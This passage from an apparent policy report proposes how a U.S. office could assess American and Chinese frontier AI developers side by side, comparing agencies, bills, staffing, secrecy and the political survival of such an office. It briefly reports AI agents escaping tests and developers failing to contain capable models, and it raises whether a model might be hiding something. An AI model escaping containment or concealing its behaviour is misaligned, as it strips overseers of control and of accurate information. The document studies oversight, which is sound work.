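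Senator Jim Banks tried to give the committee better questions in a March letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. The letter is included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked how Chinese developers' security practices and frameworks compare with American ones, and how Chinese scientists and officials think about the risks of very advanced AI. He also asked how accurately the United States could estimate the capability gap, and what it would need to know to do better. These are very close to the questions Marshall would have asked. But Banks used American practice as the standard. If developers in both countries monitored their agents badly, the committee could truthfully reply that the two countries were about equal, and Banks would not learn of the problem.

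### How do the candidates compare?

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each candidate meets four of the needs.

| Candidate | Secrets about foreign developers | American developers' records | Technical staff | Distance from policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Good | Mostly what suppliers share | None of its own | Poor |
| Restored ONA | Good | No special access | Probably few | Good by tradition |
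| CAISI | Limited | Best, but voluntary | Best, but too few | Fair |
| Intelligence agencies | Best | Public or volunteered only | Some | Weaker since October 2026 |
| White House task force | Good | Voluntary | Borrowed | Poor |
| Independent body | Only if the government allows it | By agreement | Could pay more | Best |

CAISI has people who can judge a test, and developers already give them access. But its mandate is for unclassified work, its budget is small, and its publications have been halted. It also belongs to a department whose secretary used one of its reports to announce American dominance. The ONA, which Hegseth closed and then restored in 2025, has staff who know how to compare rivals over decades and are used to working with secret information, but they have never had to judge whether an AI model was hiding something.

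The White House task force has the most powerful readers. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Counted from the October 4 announcement, the deadline is about February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. But Trump gave the task force the job of keeping America ahead in AI, so it may find it difficult to conclude that America is the main source of danger.

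The task force might also struggle to get candid information from companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no budget or legal authority. One of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from tests. Even if that investigation is fully justified, a company's lawyers would hesitate to give the task force incident logs that Ferguson could use against the company.

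American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Since 1976 they have sent confidential reports to NASA instead, and the regulator generally does not use those reports to penalise them. An assessment office could work the same way if Congress barred enforcement agencies from using what companies told the office, at least where a company had reported promptly and hidden nothing.

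An independent body, such as a commission or a research centre like RAND, would have the most freedom to criticise both companies and officials, but it would see secret material only if the government agreed. A congressional body like the GAO would be harder for an administration to close. The GAO has already tested American companies' safeguards against misuse, although comparing American and Chinese companies over many years would be a very different job.

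### Which proposals would assess the United States too?

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed the most detailed plan for a Pentagon office, in an amendment to the next year's defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or outdo human experts across many fields. The initiative would review American developers' safety frameworks, run wargames about AI crises and plan the government's response to them. It would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure facility.

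Harrigan would also create a separate cell of analysts to follow China and other adversaries. The cell would write a classified assessment at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key people and their suppliers. It would look for weaknesses that the United States could exploit and for strategies to avoid threats from the competition itself.

The proposal therefore contains most of the parts of a net assessment, but it gives nobody the job of putting them together. One group would read OpenAI's framework and the other would study Chinese programmes. A short additional clause requiring a yearly comparison of both countries' developers would fix this. The cell would also focus more on military and intelligence uses than on how careful developers are. It would recommend changes to export controls after judging whether they worked, which is a large policy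 role for an assessor.

The staffing rules are better. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and the hiring standards would cover alignment research. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working at leading AI laboratories and companies. They would learn a great deal there, but some would presumably hope to get a job at the same company later, and might judge it more kindly as a result.

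Fist and colleagues recommend studying both countries, but through separate agencies. CAISI would have at least 184 staff and would place some of them inside American companies to watch internal projects and see how each company handled risk. It would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The intelligence agencies would study China. Rosen and Covino come closer to combining the two efforts. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to bring together secret reporting and what CAISI learns from companies and outside evaluators. This is mainly meant to warn people who defend computer networks, but the same arrangement could support a longer study.

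Earlier bills made comparison the main purpose. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Mark Warner and Todd Young introduced the Global Technology Leadership Act, which followed a similar bill from the year before. It would have created an Office of Global Competition Analysis, with experts from several departments, to compare the United States with other countries in important technologies. Neither bill became law. Unlike Harrigan's cell, the office would have looked at the American side, but its task would have been to judge who was ahead. A country can be ahead and still be in great danger, as the calculations about relative and absolute safety showed.

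Britain tried a different arrangement in 2022, when its Ministry of Defence set up the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. From the start, the office's job included challenging the ministry's own plans to find their weak points. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a British office would have the advantage of being able to treat both as foreign. It could also draw on UK AISI's testers. But UK AISI gets its access from American companies that can withdraw it, so Britain might hesitate to publish a harsh judgment.

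The best design may be a small permanent staff that borrows people from CAISI and the intelligence agencies and gets help from ONA on the method. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which had the right to ask any agency for information, is a useful model. Borrowed CAISI staff could handle the company records under CAISI's agreements, if the companies consented, while the intelligence staff handled the secret intelligence about China. The two groups would then write one report together. Such an office would be cheap, but it would depend on other agencies to lend it their best people, which they are usually reluctant to do.

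### Could the office survive giving bad news?

McNamara had the Net Evaluation Subcommittee abolished soon after a briefing that angered him. The Pentagon's recent record suggests that an assessment office would still be easy to close.

Hegseth ordered ONA closed in March 2025. The Pentagon said it would move the staff to more essential work and draw up a plan to rebuild the office around the department's priorities. Critics such as Grassley had complained for years about ONA's contracts and thin output, so the decision had some basis. Defenders such as Krepinevich replied that the government was discarding its best source of long-term thinking. The department brought ONA back in October, on a smaller scale.

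The office's return shows that it wasn't closed simply to get rid of unwelcome analysis. But its staff now know who can close it again, and "the department's priorities" is an uncomfortable standard for people whose job includes questioning them. A seven-month interruption would also matter more for AI than for navies, because Chinese developers take about that long to match the best American models. An office that stopped for that long would miss most of a generation of models.

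A law that requires an office to exist may not protect its staffing. Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to grade their own weapons. The weapons the office checks increasingly use AI. The law still requires the office to exist, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to about 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes.

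It has also become harder to find out who is responsible for AI at the Pentagon. After the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, the office's website stopped listing anyone except its two top officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI system for command and targeting. An anonymous source told her several other senior posts were unfilled. Stanley had said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, and reorganisations often leave temporary gaps, but a former military official said that secrecy about who was in charge raised the risk of misuse. Vincent also quotes a former Pentagon executive who thought reorganising was normal but hiding the leadership was not.

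Congress could make a new office somewhat safer by giving it a minimum staff size, its own line in the budget and a director with a fixed term, and by requiring it to report directly to Congress. A determined administration could still ignore the office, but closing it or cutting its resources would require a public argument, and perhaps a vote, rather than just a memorandum.

### How much should be secret?

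Some secrecy is unavoidable. A published account of how Moonshot tests its models might reveal who told the Americans, and companies would not hand over their records if competitors could read them. A list of American developers that are slow to notice break-ins would also help attackers.

But if an assessment is secret, outsiders can't read it and correct its mistakes. Most of ONA's assessments remain classified, so people still argue about whether they were any good. Secrecy also doesn't reliably prevent political misuse. Team B's work was secret, but a false account of its influence reached the newspapers within days.

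The U.S. Congress chose a sensible compromise for the steering committee. The deputy secretary must publish an unclassified report and may add a classified annex. An AI assessment office could go further by publishing its measures before it had any results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek. A few outside experts with clearances could also read the whole assessment and publish a short opinion on whether the public part summarized it fairly. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public and private estimates.

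The office could also declassify its work much sooner than ONA did. Details about a submarine can stay sensitive for thirty years, but most facts about how a particular AI model behaved in 2026 will have little value to a rival by 2029. The office would still need to keep secret the names of informants and any lasting weaknesses in a company's security. It could release most of the rest after two or three years, early enough for critics to check its judgment while the same people still worked there.

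Outside checking also depends on evaluators who volunteer to do it. The FTC may have good questions for METR about what its staff knew and did, but if evaluators conclude that examining a dangerous incident leads to a federal investigation, fewer will volunteer to examine the next one.

### Who would use the findings?

The government's own testers had little influence over the mid-2026 decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which is discouraging. A net assessment delivered the same week would probably not have changed that. Officials would have needed it months earlier, so that they already knew which companies tended to miss which problems.

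Findings are easier to use when people have agreed beforehand what they are for. Rosen and Covino would connect warning signs about foreign AI to prepared responses, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defences. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to draft thresholds for the risks of AI that does AI research. If developers crossed one, officials would consider moving people and computing power toward safety work and useful applications. An assessment office could tell them how close each country's developers were to such a threshold. Officials would still have to use their judgment, but they would already know which responses to consider.

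Congress could also use the findings if the administration lost interest. The steering committee will exist for eleven months after its report is due but has no further deadlines, and Basumallik and colleagues think Congress could keep it working through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. Banks's letter is an example of what one interested senator can do, although getting a useful briefing is much harder than asking for one.

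Selective use of the findings may be a bigger danger than neglect. Suppose an assessment found that Chinese developers tested too little for loss of control and that American developers had failed to contain their most capable models. Officials who favour tighter chip controls could quote the first finding, and American companies could use it to argue against new rules at home. Fewer people in Washington would have a reason to quote the second. A balanced assessment could therefore lead to a policy as one-sided as if nobody had studied the American side. The office couldn't prevent this, but its public summary could put each finding about China next to the matching finding about the United States, so that anyone who looked up a quotation would see both.
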